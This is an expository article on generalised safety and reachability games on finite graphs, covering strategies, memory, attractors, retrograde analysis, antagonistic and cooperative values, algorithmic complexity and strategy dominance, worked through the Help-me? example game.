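# Generalised safety and reachability games on finite graphs: comparing strategies by their payoffs

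## What is a safety or reachability game, and what do payoffs add to it?

A game on a graph models interaction between players who take turns moving a token along the edges of a finite directed graph, possibly forever. In a reachability game, one player tries to bring the token to a target, while in a safety game, one player tries to keep it out of a forbidden region. Both have only two results, a win or a loss. Generalised safety/reachability games allow more. The token may stop at any of several final vertices, each worth a different whole number to the player under study, and a play in which it never stops is worth 0.

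Computer scientists study such games mainly because of programs that run indefinitely, such as a lift controller, which must respond to whatever its surroundings do. *Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual translation. One player chooses the actions of the system, and the other chooses the actions of the environment, which the system cannot control. Analysing the game gives guarantees that hold however the environment behaves. A winning strategy then describes a correct program, and constructing one automatically is called reactive synthesis. According to the publisher's description of the textbook *Games on Graphs* (2026), the models came out of the study of automata and logic and later became important for synthesis.

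### The graph, the token and the strategies

A game graph has finitely many vertices, and each vertex with more than one outgoing edge belongs to one player. A token moves along the edges, and the owner of the vertex it is on chooses which outgoing edge it takes. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move on. Chance plays no part, the players never move simultaneously, and everyone sees every move. The graph below comes from *Beyond admissibility* (Basset, Jecker and colleagues, 2018), which defines the generalised games. The token starts at v0.

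| Vertex | Who moves there | Where the token can go next |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | protagonist | v1 or l1 |
| v1 | antagonist | v0 or l2 |
| l1 | no choice | l1 |
| l2 | no choice | l2 |

The protagonist is the player whose results we study, and the antagonist is everybody else. A game may have many players, but the protagonist's result depends only on which moves the others make, so we can treat them as one player. Basset and colleagues assume nothing about what the others want, so despite the name "antagonist", the protagonist has to allow for help as well as obstruction. Most textbooks instead study zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

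A play is an infinite path taken by the token, and a history is a finite beginning of a play. In the graph above, v0 v1 v0 l1 l1 l1 … is a play, and v0 v1 v0 is one of its histories. Once the token reaches l1, it keeps moving from l1 to l1. This convention makes every play infinite, so games that stop don't need a separate rule. In every play from v0, the token either alternates between v0 and v1 for ever or eventually moves to l1 (by the protagonist's choice) or l2 (by the antagonist's) and stays there.

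A strategy gives a player's next move after every history that ends at one of that player's vertices. Formally, it is a function σ that maps each such history h to a vertex σ(h), where an edge leads from the last vertex of h to σ(h). The move may depend on the whole history, including how often the token has visited a vertex. A starting vertex and a strategy for each player determine exactly one play. If only one player's strategy is fixed, many plays are possible, depending on how the other player moves.

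On the four-vertex graph, the protagonist decides at each visit to v0 whether to give the antagonist another turn at v1 or leave for l1. For each k = 0, 1, 2, …, let s_k be the strategy of moving to v1 on the first k visits to v0 and to l1 on the next. Let s_ω be the strategy of always moving to v1. These are the protagonist's only strategies if we ignore choices at histories that the strategy itself rules out. For example, s_0 must formally specify a move after the history v0 v1 v0, but a protagonist who follows s_0 leaves for l1 at once and never reaches that history, so the choice cannot affect any play.

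### How much a strategy has to remember

A strategy written out in full is an infinite table, which is awkward to turn into a program. Some strategies have a short description. In a positional strategy, each move depends only on the current vertex, not on how the token got there. A player has only finitely many positional strategies. For example, a player who controls ten vertices with two outgoing edges each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

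The textbook *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023, first public version) defines a finite-memory strategy by a finite set of memory states, including an initial state, and two functions. The update function takes the current memory state and the token's latest move and returns the new memory state. The next-move function takes the current vertex and the current memory state and returns the player's move. This is a Mealy automaton, a machine that reads a symbol at each step and outputs an answer, where the symbols are the vertices visited and the answers are moves. A positional strategy is a finite-memory strategy with a single memory state.

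Both s_0 and s_ω are positional, since s_0 always prescribes l1 at v0 and s_ω always prescribes v1. The strategies in between need memory. An automaton for s_2 can use the states "no visits yet", "one visit" and "two visits", advance by one state each time it sends the token to v1, and choose l1 in the last state. In general, s_k needs exactly k + 1 states. As long as the antagonist keeps returning the token, the automaton reads the same vertices on every round trip, so its memory state at one visit to v0 determines its memory state at the next. If it were in the same state at two of the first k + 1 visits, its behaviour would repeat, and it would either have chosen l1 too early or never choose it at all. Therefore, no fixed finite number of states is enough for every s_k.

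A player may also need memory to win. The textbook gives the example of a single vertex with two loops, where a player wins by using each loop infinitely often. A positional strategy fails because it picks the same loop every time. Two memory states are enough, because they let the player alternate between the loops. Reachability and safety games are simpler, because a player who can win them can do so with a positional strategy.

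### Reaching and avoiding

A reachability game consists of a game graph and a set F of target vertices. The player who wants to reach the target wins a play if the token visits F at least once. A safety game consists of a game graph and a set of bad vertices, and the player who wants to stay safe wins a play if the token never visits that set. In either game, a player's strategy wins from a vertex if that player wins every play that starts there and follows the strategy.

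A reachability game for one player is a safety game for the opponent on the same graph, with the target set F as the bad set. Every play either visits F or avoids it, so if one player wins exactly the plays that visit F, the opponent wins exactly the plays that avoid it.

In the four-vertex graph, for example, if the protagonist wants to reach l2, the antagonist can return the token from v1 to v0 every time. The token then never reaches l2, so the protagonist has no winning strategy from v0. For the antagonist, this is a safety game with bad vertex l2, and always returning the token is a winning strategy. If the target includes both l1 and l2, the protagonist wins by moving the token to l1 immediately, and the antagonist, who now has to keep the token away from both vertices, loses.

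A player who wins by reaching a target knows it after finitely many moves, when the token first visits the target. A player who wants to stay safe also learns of a loss after finitely many moves, but can't be sure of a win as long as the token can still reach the bad set.

The two players cannot both have a winning strategy from the same vertex, because playing those strategies against each other would produce a single play that both players win. In some games neither player has a winning strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the players move at the same time. For reachability games, however, Bertrand and colleagues prove that from every vertex one of the two players has a positional winning strategy. By symmetry, the same holds for safety games.

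### From wins to payoffs

A win-or-lose condition cannot express that a result is acceptable but not the best. Suppose that on the four-vertex graph l1 is a decent outcome and l2 a better one. If the target is l2 alone, no strategy of the protagonist wins, so the classical condition does not distinguish between them. If the target includes both l1 and l2, then s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on all win, and the condition still does not distinguish a protagonist who leaves at once from one who first gives the antagonist ten chances to help.

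Basset and colleagues put numbers on the outcomes. In their definition, certain vertices of the graph are leaves. A leaf ℓ has one outgoing edge, which returns to ℓ, and it carries an integer n_ℓ, which may be negative. The protagonist's payoff p(ρ) from a play ρ is then

- p(ρ) = n_ℓ, if ρ reaches the leaf ℓ (and so stays there for ever);
- p(ρ) = 0, if ρ reaches no leaf.

A play can reach at most one leaf, so its payoff is always well defined. Two leaves with the same payoff are interchangeable for the protagonist, so we can merge them and assume that each integer is the payoff of at most one leaf.

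In the classical games, all leaves have the same payoff. If every leaf has payoff 1, a play is worth 1 when it reaches a leaf and 0 otherwise, so the protagonist can guarantee 1 exactly when they can win the reachability game with the leaves as target. If every leaf has payoff −1, the game is a safety game, because the protagonist's best possible payoff is 0, which they get by never reaching a leaf. In a general reachability or safety game, the token may be able to leave the target, but the first visit already decides who wins. One can therefore replace the outgoing edges of every target vertex with a loop, which turns these vertices into leaves without changing who wins from any vertex.

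A game with integer payoffs gives a classical reachability or safety game on the same graph for each number x, where the goal is a payoff of at least x. Endless play has payoff 0. If x is positive, endless play is therefore not enough, and the play must reach a leaf with payoff at least x, which is a reachability condition. If x is zero or negative, endless play is enough, and the play only has to avoid leaves with payoff less than x, which is a safety condition.

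Comparisons between strategies in these games depend only on the order of the payoffs, including where 0, the payoff of endless play, falls among them. Replacing payoffs of 1 and 2 with 5 and 900 therefore changes none of the comparisons. Adding a constant to every leaf's payoff can change them, because it can move a leaf from below 0 to above it and so make an outcome that was worse than endless play better than it. Some authors, such as Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025) in *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, drop the numbers and give each player a ranking of the final positions and one further outcome, ∞, which covers all infinite plays.

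A game can also go on for ever when both players play their best. *Deterministic Graphical Games Revisited*, by Andersson, Hansen and colleagues, gives a small zero-sum example in which one player wants a high payoff, the other wants a low one, and endless play has payoff 0. The low player can end the game with payoff 1 or pass the token to the high player, who can end it with payoff −1 or pass it back. Ending the game is worse for either player than endless play, so both keep passing.

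### Why the past does not count

A payoff is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite beginning of a play does not change it. In these games, this follows directly from the definition. Let h be a history, ρ a play that continues it, and hρ the two joined together. The play hρ ends in the leaf ℓ exactly when ρ does, and it never reaches a leaf exactly when ρ never does, so p(hρ) = p(ρ).

The textbook nevertheless lists reachability and safety among the prefix-dependent conditions, and both statements are correct. Suppose a target vertex t has a single edge, to a vertex u whose only edge is a loop. The play t u u u … visits the target and wins the reachability game, but without its first vertex it becomes u u u …, which loses. This happens because the token can leave the target. If t is a leaf, the token stays there, and every later part of the play still contains the visit. The payoffs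 a player can still force, or reach with help, therefore depend on where the token is and not on the route it took. A player may still want to remember the route, as in the strategies s_k.

### Other names for the same games

Washburn introduced this class of games in 1990 under an earlier name, "deterministic graphical games", where "deterministic" means that there are no chance moves. His games had two players with opposite preferences, and Boros and colleagues extend the name to any number of players. Andersson and colleagues allow real payoffs rather than just integers, but a finite graph has finitely many leaves, so integers can express the same ordering of payoffs.

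Washburn treated every infinite play as a draw, so several later papers call such games "chess-like". Etessami's lecture slides *Games on Graphs*, which share their title with the textbook, describe an example called unbounded chess. Chess has finitely many positions, so any sufficiently long game repeats one. If we drop the rules that stop a game artificially and count an endless game as a draw, chess becomes a game in which a token moves on an enormous finite graph. Leaves are worth 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and infinite play is worth 0.

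The similarly named "generalised reachability games" of Bose and colleagues are different games, in which a player must visit all of several target sets, in any order, to win. The result is still a win or a loss. Deciding who wins is much harder than in an ordinary reachability game. The problem is PSPACE-complete, so a fast general method is very unlikely to exist.

### The Help-me? game

The four-vertex graph becomes the Help-me? game of Basset and colleagues when l1 has payoff 1 and l2 has payoff 2. Whenever the token is at v0, the protagonist can move it to l1 and get 1, or move it to v1. At v1, the antagonist can move it to l2, which gives the protagonist 2, or send it back to v0. If the protagonist always moves to v1 and the antagonist always sends the token back, it alternates between v0 and v1 forever and the payoff is 0.

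An antagonist's strategy here specifies only on which visit to v1, if any, the antagonist helps by moving to l2. The table gives the protagonist's payoff against an antagonist who moves to l2 on the first visit, one who returns the token twice and moves to l2 on the third, and one who always returns it.

| Protagonist's strategy | Help on the first visit | Help on the third visit | No help ever |
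|---|---|---|---|
| s_0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s_1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s_2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| s_3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| s_ω | 2 | 2 | 0 |

We can check an entry by following the token. If the protagonist plays s_2 and the antagonist would help on the third visit, the play is v0 v1 v0 v1 v0 l1 l1 …, and the payoff is 1 because the protagonist gives up just before the help comes. With s_3, the play is v0 v1 v0 v1 v0 v1 l2 l2 …, and the payoff is 2. In general, s_k gives payoff 2 if the antagonist helps on visit k or earlier, and 1 otherwise. The rows for s_1 and s_2 are the same only because the table leaves out the antagonist who helps on the second visit. Against that antagonist, s_1 gives 1 and s_2 gives 2.

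Each s_k with k ≥ 1 thus guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and leaves some chance of 2, which grows with k. The strategy s_ω achieves a payoff of 2 against every antagonist who eventually helps, which no s_k does. It is also the only strategy in the game that can end with a payoff of 0.

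## What payoff can a player guarantee or hope for, and how fast can it be computed?

In the Help-me? game, a protagonist who plays s_1 gets 1 at worst and 2 at best. With s_ω, the worst payoff is 0 and the best is again 2. We call the worst payoff of a strategy its antagonistic value and the best payoff its cooperative value. Let σ be a strategy of the protagonist and h a history that can occur under σ. For each strategy τ of the antagonist, let p(h, σ, τ) be the payoff when play continues from h with σ against τ. Then

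- aVal(h, σ) is the minimum of p(h, σ, τ) over all τ;
- cVal(h, σ) is the maximum of p(h, σ, τ) over all τ.

A vertex v also has values, which depend on what the protagonist's strategies can achieve from there:

- aVal(v) is the maximum of aVal(v, σ) over all σ, the highest payoff the protagonist can guarantee;
- cVal(v) is the maximum of cVal(v, σ) over all σ, the highest payoff possible with the antagonist's help;
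- acVal(v) is the maximum of cVal(v, σ) over only those σ with aVal(v, σ) = aVal(v), the highest payoff still possible for a protagonist who gives up none of the guarantee.

The first two values are standard. The antagonistic-cooperative value, acVal, comes from Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2016). Their paper, *Admissibility in Quantitative Graph Games*, covers a wider class of payoffs and uses infima and suprema where we use minima and maxima, because in some games no strategy attains the best value. In one of its examples, a player earns 1 for each visit to a certain vertex but collects only after leaving for good, so every strategy that collects is worse than one that makes another visit first. This cannot happen in our games, which have only finitely many payoffs.

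For the Help-me? game, we can list the values of every strategy from v0:

| Strategy | aVal | cVal |
|---|---|---|
| s_0 | 1 | 1 |
| s_k, for any k ≥ 1 | 1 | 2 |
| s_ω | 0 | 2 |

The protagonist has no other strategies, so aVal(v0) = 1 and cVal(v0) = 2. Since s_1 guarantees 1 and can yield 2, acVal(v0) is also 2.

In general, aVal(v) ≤ acVal(v) ≤ cVal(v), and all three can differ. Suppose we give the protagonist a third move at v0, to a new vertex w, where the antagonist must choose between a leaf worth 3 and a leaf worth −1. A payoff of 3 is now possible, so cVal(v0) = 3. The protagonist can still guarantee 1 by avoiding w, so aVal(v0) = 1. Moving to w risks −1, so the best payoff possible while keeping that guarantee is 2, and acVal(v0) = 2.

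Listing strategies is hopeless in larger games, since a player usually has infinitely many. The algorithms below work on the graph instead.

### Attractors

Take a plain reachability game first. We can find all the vertices from which the protagonist wins by starting at the target and working backwards:

1. Put every target vertex in a set A.
2. Add each of the protagonist's vertices that has at least one edge into A.
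3. Add each of the antagonist's vertices whose edges all lead into A.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they add nothing new.

The final set A is the attractor of the target, and the protagonist wins from every vertex in it. To prove this, we can number the vertices in the order they joined A, with 0 for the target vertices. Outside the target, each of the protagonist's vertices in A has an edge to a vertex with a lower number, and all edges from the antagonist's vertices in A lead to lower numbers. If the protagonist always takes such an edge, the number falls with every move until the token reaches the target.

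A protagonist vertex outside A has no edge into A, because otherwise step 2 would have added it. An antagonist vertex outside A has at least one edge that stays outside A, because otherwise step 3 would have added it. If the antagonist always takes such an edge, the token never reaches the target. Both players' strategies depend only on the current vertex, so positional strategies are enough in these games.

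A faster version avoids scanning the whole graph in every round by keeping a counter for each of the antagonist's vertices, which starts at the number of edges leaving that vertex. Whenever a vertex joins A, the algorithm goes back along the edges that enter it. If an edge comes from a protagonist's vertex, that vertex joins at once. If it comes from an antagonist's vertex, that vertex's counter falls by one, and the vertex joins when the counter reaches zero. The algorithm handles each edge at most once, so its running time is O(m), which means at most proportional to the number of edges m.

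Chess programmers call this backward computation retrograde analysis, and Thomas Ströhlein published the first endgames solved this way in 1970. *Perfect-Information Games with Cycles* (Andersson, 2009) describes it as a folklore method that several research communities rediscovered independently. The method also gives a simple proof of a claim Ernst Zermelo made about chess in 1913, that a player who can force a win can do so in fewer moves than there are positions. Zermelo's proof assumed that the opponent would make the same move whenever a position recurred. Dénes König pointed out this gap, and a 1927 paper by König contains a correct argument. With attractors, the numbers along a winning play fall at every move, so no vertex occurs twice.

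### One payoff at a time

The games are "generalised" because guaranteeing a payoff of at least q is a reachability game when q is positive and a safety game otherwise. In the reachability game, the target is the set of leaves worth q or more. Attractors also solve the safety game. We compute the set of vertices from which the antagonist can force the token into a leaf worth less than q, and the protagonist can guarantee at least q from every other vertex.

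The only candidates for aVal(v) are the payoffs of the leaves and 0. aVal(v) is the largest candidate q for which the protagonist wins from v. At the next higher candidate, the antagonist wins with a strategy that keeps the protagonist's payoff to at most q. Therefore, as Brenguier and colleagues observe, aVal(v) is also the value of the zero-sum game in which the antagonist tries to minimise the protagonist's payoff.

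In the Help-me? game, the protagonist can guarantee a payoff of 1 from v0 by moving to l1, so the attractor of {l1, l2} contains v0. It also contains v1, because both edges from v1 then lead into the attractor. For a payoff of 2, the target is l2 alone. The antagonist can avoid l2 by taking the other edge from v1, so the attractor contains only l2. Hence aVal is 1 at both v0 and v1.

With n leaves, this method computes at most n + 1 attractors and takes O(mn) time. John Romein and Henri Bal used a similar method to solve awari, a board game in which players capture stones. They made one pass through their database for each possible payoff, from −48 to 48, and found that the game is a draw with best play. Andersson notes that their method would solve any game of our kind in time proportional to mn.

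### All payoffs in one pass

Andersson and colleagues give a version of retrograde analysis in which the protagonist wants a high payoff and the antagonist a low one. Once the payoffs are sorted, the algorithm takes only one pass.

1. Sort the leaves by payoff.
2. Take an extreme leaf t, meaning the leaf with the greatest payoff if that payoff is positive, or the leaf with the least payoff if that one is negative.
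3. Go through the edges that enter t from other vertices. Suppose first that t has the greatest payoff.
   - If the edge comes from a protagonist's vertex u, no move from u can be better. Give u the payoff of t as its value and merge u with t: delete all edges out of u and redirect the edges into u so that they enter t.
   - If it comes from an antagonist's vertex that has another outgoing edge, discard the edge.
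   - If it is the only edge left at an antagonist's vertex, the antagonist has to take it. Merge that vertex with t as well.

If t has the least payoff instead, swap the two players in these rules.
4. When no more edges enter t, remove t and go back to step 2.
5. When no leaf with a non-zero payoff remains, give every remaining vertex the value 0.

Discarding an edge is safe because the move along it is never better than the alternatives. If the leaf t has the greatest payoff, the antagonist loses nothing by moving elsewhere, whether play then ends in another leaf or never ends. The same argument, with the players swapped, applies to the leaf with the least payoff.

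On the Help-me? game, the computation takes three steps:

| Extreme leaf | Edge into it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| l2, payoff 2 | v1 → l2 | The antagonist can move to v0 instead, so we discard the edge. |
| l1, payoff 1 | v0 → l1 | The protagonist can do no better, so v0 gets the value 1 and merges with l1. |
| l1, payoff 1 | v1 → l1 (before the merger, v1 → v0) | The antagonist has no other move left, so v1 gets the value 1. |

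If we change the payoff of l1 to −1, the first step stays the same. Then l1 is the leaf with the least payoff. The edge v0 → l1 belongs to the protagonist, who can move to v1 instead, so we discard that edge too. No leaf remains, and both vertices get the value 0, the payoff of passing the token back and forth forever.

Backward induction is an easier method for graphs without cycles. It evaluates each vertex after all of its successors, so it cannot start on the Help-me? game, where the values of v0 and v1 depend on each other. Stopping every play at the first repeated vertex and scoring it 0 gives a finite game with the same value at the start, but Andersson points out that the resulting graph can be exponentially larger. Retrograde analysis avoids this growth by following the order of the payoffs rather than the order of the moves.

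### From values to strategies

A player who knows the value of every vertex may still have to work out how to move. In an example from Andersson and colleagues, the antagonist owns the first vertex and can only move to the second. There the protagonist can move to a leaf worth 1 or back to the first vertex. Both vertices have value 1, so moving back does not lower the value, but a protagonist who always moves back never reaches the leaf and gets 0.

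The same problem arises in the Help-me? game. aVal is 1 at both v0 and v1, so every move to v1 preserves the guarantee. But a protagonist who always moves to v1 plays s_ω, which guarantees only 0. Andersson compares this with the chess endgame of king and queen against king, where a player can stay in winning positions indefinitely without giving checkmate.

An algorithm can recover good strategies from the values by first deleting every edge between vertices with different values. The protagonist never gains by moving to a vertex with a lower value, and has no edge to one with a higher value, since that edge would make the current vertex worth more too. The same holds for the antagonist with "lower" and "higher" swapped. The deletions split the graph into pieces, each with a single value, and retrograde analysis on each piece gives the moves. This takes O(m) time in total, because no piece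 has more than one payoff to sort.

In a piece with a positive value, the protagonist follows the attractor of the leaf and so gets closer to the leaf with every move. In a piece with a negative value, the antagonist must make progress, and the protagonist may move anywhere within the piece. In a piece with value 0, neither player needs to make progress. If the antagonist mistakenly moves to a piece with a higher value, the protagonist continues with the strategy for that piece. This can happen only finitely often, so play eventually stays in one piece, whose value is at least that of the starting piece.

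For the Help-me? game, we delete v1 → l2, since the values 1 and 2 differ. In the remaining piece, the protagonist moves from v0 to l1 and the antagonist from v1 to v0. The protagonist's strategy is therefore s_0, which guarantees 1 but rules out 2.

### Solving for every vertex

Andersson and colleagues distinguish strong from weak solutions. A strong solution gives the value of every vertex and, for each player, one positional strategy that is optimal from every vertex. A weak solution gives only the value of a chosen starting vertex and strategies that are optimal from there. Suppose the antagonist starts and can either end the game at a leaf worth 0 or let the protagonist choose between leaves worth 0 and 1. The value at the start is 0. If the antagonist mistakenly passes the move, the protagonist may choose the leaf worth 0 in a weak solution but must choose the leaf worth 1 in a strong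 solution.

Washburn's original paper, *Deterministic graphical games*, contains an algorithm for strong solutions that runs in time cubic in the number of vertices. Retrograde analysis takes O(n log n) time to sort the leaves and O(m) for everything else, for a total of O(m + n log n). When all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1, as in chess, the sorting is trivial and the whole computation takes linear time.

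Andersson and colleagues show that an algorithm that uses the payoffs only by comparing them in pairs cannot find a strong solution without the comparisons needed for sorting. If a protagonist's vertex and an antagonist's vertex each have edges to the same two leaves, with positive payoffs x and y, the protagonist's vertex has the value max(x, y) and the antagonist's has min(x, y), so their values give the two payoffs in order.

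A sorting network is a fixed arrangement of such pairs that sorts any n numbers. If we build one as a game, the values of its last vertices are the n payoffs in sorted order. An algorithm that computes the value of every vertex therefore also sorts the payoffs, and comparison sorting takes on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case.

This bound does not rule out an O(m)-time algorithm. Asymptotically, the smallest known sorting networks have on the order of n log n pairs, so the game has that many edges too, and n log n comparisons are at most linear in the size of the graph. The bound also does not apply to algorithms that use payoffs in ways other than comparing them, such as by reading the digits of integers.

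### Solving for one starting vertex

If we need the value of only one vertex, most of the sorting is unnecessary. Andersson and colleagues include in their paper a method found by Mike Paterson, which repeatedly halves the set of possible payoffs by merging leaves. Merging two leaves with neighbouring payoffs of the same sign affects only the vertices whose value was one of those two payoffs. The signs must agree because a merged leaf cannot be both better and worse than endless play.

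The algorithm first merges all positive leaves into one and all negative leaves into another. Retrograde analysis on this game gives the sign of every vertex's value in O(m) time. Suppose the starting vertex has a positive value. Each round then splits the remaining payoffs at their median, merges the leaves in each half, and solves the resulting game to find which half contains the starting vertex's value. The algorithm discards the other half and the vertices whose values lie in it. Finding a median takes linear time, so the total number of comparisons is proportional to n + n/2 + n/4 + …, which is less than 2n. But there are about log n rounds, and each may take O(m) time.

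Andersson and colleagues improve on this in two ways. First, they stop halving and sort the remaining payoffs once sorting takes only O(n) time. This is possible when about n/log n payoffs remain, which takes about log log n rounds of halving. Second, they split the payoffs into more than two groups. Solving the merged game already takes O(m) time, so the algorithm can also spend O(m) time on splitting, which allows finer splits as fewer payoffs remain.

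| Method | Solves for | Running time | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washburn | every vertex | cubic in the number of vertices | not stated |
| Sorting, then retrograde analysis | every vertex | O(m + n log n) | O(n log n) |
| Paterson's halving | one vertex | O(m log n) | O(n) |
| Halving, then sorting | one vertex | O(m log log n) | O(n) |
| Finer groups | one vertex | O(m + m(log* m − log*(m/n))) | more than linear |

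The function log* in the last row counts how many times one must take the logarithm of a number before the result is 1 or less. It is at most 5 for any number up to 2^65536, so in practice this algorithm runs in linear time. In theory its running time is slightly more than linear, but it is linear when the graph has enough edges, for instance at least n log log n.

Once the value y of the starting vertex is known, finding a weak solution takes only O(m) more time. The algorithm only needs to distinguish payoffs equal to y, equal to 0, between the two, or beyond either end, so at most five leaves remain after merging. Retrograde analysis on this small set of payoffs then gives strategies that are optimal from the start.

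### Is there a linear-time algorithm?

Andersson and colleagues left open whether a comparison-based algorithm can solve these games, weakly or strongly, in O(m) time. In 2016, Chechik, Kaplan, Thorup, Zamir and Zwick announced a simple deterministic algorithm for doing so, but Gorbachev's *Bottleneck Paths Reduce to Deterministic Graphical Games* (2026) gives a counterexample, so the question is open again.

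The counterexample shows only that this algorithm fails, but Gorbachev's second result suggests why a replacement may be hard to find. In the directed bottleneck path problem, we want a path from s to t in an edge-weighted directed graph whose heaviest edge is as light as possible. Gorbachev shows how to turn any such problem into one of our games in linear time. A linear-time comparison-based algorithm for the value of one starting vertex would therefore solve the bottleneck problem in linear time. Whether that is possible has been an open question since Harold Gabow and Robert Tarjan found an O(m log* n) algorithm, where n is the number of vertices.

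Andersson had already connected the two problems in the opposite direction, by turning the games into path problems with an opponent. One player looks for a good path, and at certain vertices the opponent may delete all but one of the outgoing edges. The known algorithms are slightly slower than linear time, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

### What help can add

The cooperative value is easier to compute because both players work towards the same payoff, so cVal is, as Brenguier and colleagues put it, the value of a one-player game. If a path leads from v to a leaf with a positive payoff, cVal(v) is the greatest payoff among the leaves that v can reach. If there is no such path but the token can reach a cycle that contains no leaf, cVal(v) = 0, since the players can go round the cycle for ever. If every play from v ends in a leaf, cVal(v) is the greatest of those leaves'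 payoffs, even if it is negative.

Once the payoffs are sorted, a single backward search computes cVal for all vertices in O(m) time. The search starts from the leaf with the greatest payoff and labels every vertex that can reach it. It then repeats this for each leaf in decreasing order of payoff, skipping vertices that already have a label. It handles endless play after the positive leaves and before the negative ones. In the Help-me? game, the search from l2 goes back to v1 and then to v0, so both have a cooperative value of 2.

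To compute acVal(v), we again search for the best path from v, but only through vertices where the player can still guarantee aVal(v). Let W be the set of vertices u with aVal(u) ≥ aVal(v). Then acVal(v) is the cooperative value of v in the graph restricted to W. Brenguier and colleagues state this for prefix-independent payoffs in general, and the proof for our games is short.

If a strategy guarantees aVal(v), no play that follows it can leave W, because from a vertex with a lower value the antagonist could force a payoff below aVal(v). The strategy's best possible payoff is therefore at most that of the best path in W. The protagonist can reach this payoff by following such a path while the antagonist cooperates. If the antagonist leaves the path, the token is still in W, since an antagonist's move never lowers aVal. The protagonist then switches to a strategy that guarantees the value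 of the current vertex, which is at least aVal(v).

In the Help-me? game, aVal(v0) = 1 and no vertex has a lower value, so W contains the whole graph. The path v0 v1 l2 gives acVal(v0) = 2. In the extended game with the vertex w, aVal(w) = −1, so we delete w. The leaf worth 3 can then no longer be reached, so acVal(v0) is still 2.

After computing aVal, we can find acVal for a single vertex with one search. To find it for all vertices, we need at most one search for each different value of aVal. There are at most n + 1 such values, so the searches take O(mn) time.

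The proof also shows that two memory states suffice for the protagonist, one for "still on the path" and one for "the antagonist has left it", because a best path need not repeat a vertex before it reaches a leaf or closes a cycle. Positional strategies are enough to attain aVal and cVal separately, but attaining aVal and acVal together can require memory. In the Help-me? game, the protagonist has only two positional strategies, and s_0 gives up the chance of 2 while s_ω gives up the guarantee of 1. The proof constructs s_1, which moves to v1 once and takes l1 if the token comes back.

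### The values of a given strategy

Once the protagonist has fixed a finite-memory strategy, only the antagonist has choices left, so we can also find the strategy's values by path search. We search the product of the game graph and the strategy's automaton. Its vertices are pairs (v, m) of a game vertex v and a memory state m, and its edges are the moves that the strategy allows, together with the resulting memory changes. Brenguier and colleagues use this construction to compute the values at every pair.

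For s_1, let a be the memory state before the first move to v1 and b the state after it. From (v0, a), the token goes to v1 and the memory changes to b. The antagonist can then move to l2 or back to v0, where the strategy, now in memory state b, moves to l1. The product has no cycles except the loops at the leaves, and the reachable leaves are worth 1 and 2, so aVal(v0, s_1) = 1 and cVal(v0, s_1) = 2. The strategy s_ω needs only one memory state, and its product contains the cycle between v0 and v1 as well as the leaf l2, so aVal(v0, s_ω) = 0 and cVal(v0, s_ω) = 2.

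A strategy that needs infinite memory has no finite product. But Basset and colleagues point out that for every strategy and history there is a finite-memory strategy with the same antagonistic and cooperative values, so a player who cares only about these two values needs only finite memory. Strategies with the same two values can still differ. From v0, s_1 and s_50 both have the values 1 and 2, although s_50 gives the antagonist 49 more chances to help.

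## When is one strategy better than another, and can an algorithm tell?

In the Help-me? game, s_0 and s_5 both guarantee a payoff of 1, so the guarantee alone gives the protagonist no reason to prefer either, although s_5 gives the antagonist five chances to move to l2 and s_0 gives none. The cooperative value distinguishes these two strategies, but it doesn't distinguish s_1 from s_50. To tell those two apart, we need to compare them against one antagonist strategy at a time.

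### Dominance

Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two strategies of the protagonist, and let p(σ, τ) be the payoff of σ against the antagonist's strategy τ from a fixed starting vertex. Then

- σ₂ weakly dominates σ₁, written σ₁ ⪯ σ₂, if p(σ₁, τ) ≤ p(σ₂, τ) for every τ;
- σ₂ dominates σ₁, written σ₁ ≺ σ₂, if σ₁ ⪯ σ₂ and p(σ₁, τ) < p(σ₂, τ) for at least one τ.

The strategy s_50 dominates s_1. Both get 2 if the antagonist helps on the first visit to v1, and both get 1 if the antagonist never helps or would first help after the fiftieth visit. If the antagonist would first help on any visit from the second to the fiftieth, s_50 gets 2 and s_1 gets 1. A strategy that never does worse than another needs to do better against only one antagonist to dominate it. For example, s_6 dominates s_5, although it does better only against an antagonist who would first help on the sixth visit.

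The names of these relations vary. Brenguier and colleagues say "very weakly dominates" where we say "weakly dominates", and "weakly dominates" where we say "dominates". In game theory, "strictly dominates" usually means that a strategy does better against every opposing strategy, a much stronger condition. No strategy in the Help-me? game strictly dominates another in this sense.

Every strategy weakly dominates itself, and if σ₁ ⪯ σ₂ and σ₂ ⪯ σ₃, then σ₁ ⪯ σ₃. But two strategies may be incomparable, meaning that neither weakly dominates the other. For example, s_5 and s_ω are incomparable because s_5 does better against an antagonist who never helps and s_ω does better against one who helps on the sixth visit. Two different strategies can also weakly dominate each other, in which case they have the same payoff against every antagonist. This happens, for instance, if they take different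 routes to the same leaf.

Dominance requires no assumption about what the antagonist wants. Replacing s_1 with s_50 is justified because the change can't lower the payoff and may raise it. Basset and colleagues contrast this with Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. To justify playing an equilibrium strategy, a player has to assume something about the others, such as that they are rational too.

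Dominance uses no probabilities, so it can't rank some pairs of strategies, such as s_5 and s_ω. A protagonist who knew how likely the antagonist was to help could compare these two by average payoff.

Comparing the values of two strategies can rule out dominance but can't establish it. If σ₁ ⪯ σ₂, then the worst payoff of σ₁ is at most the worst payoff of σ₂, and the same holds for the best payoffs. Hence s_ω, which guarantees only 0, can't weakly dominate any s_k. However, these inequalities don't imply σ₁ ⪯ σ₂. Suppose the antagonist first moves the token to u or w, where the protagonist chooses between a leaf worth 1 and a leaf worth 2. One strategy takes 1 at u and 2 at w, and another takes 2 at u and 1 at w. Both have antagonistic value 1 and cooperative value 2, but they are incomparable because each does better against one of the antagonist's two moves.

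### Where two strategies part

The definition of weak dominance refers to every strategy of the antagonist, and there are usually infinitely many. Basset and colleagues replace this definition with a condition on the histories at which the two strategies first differ. They adapted the condition from a proof by Brenguier and colleagues.

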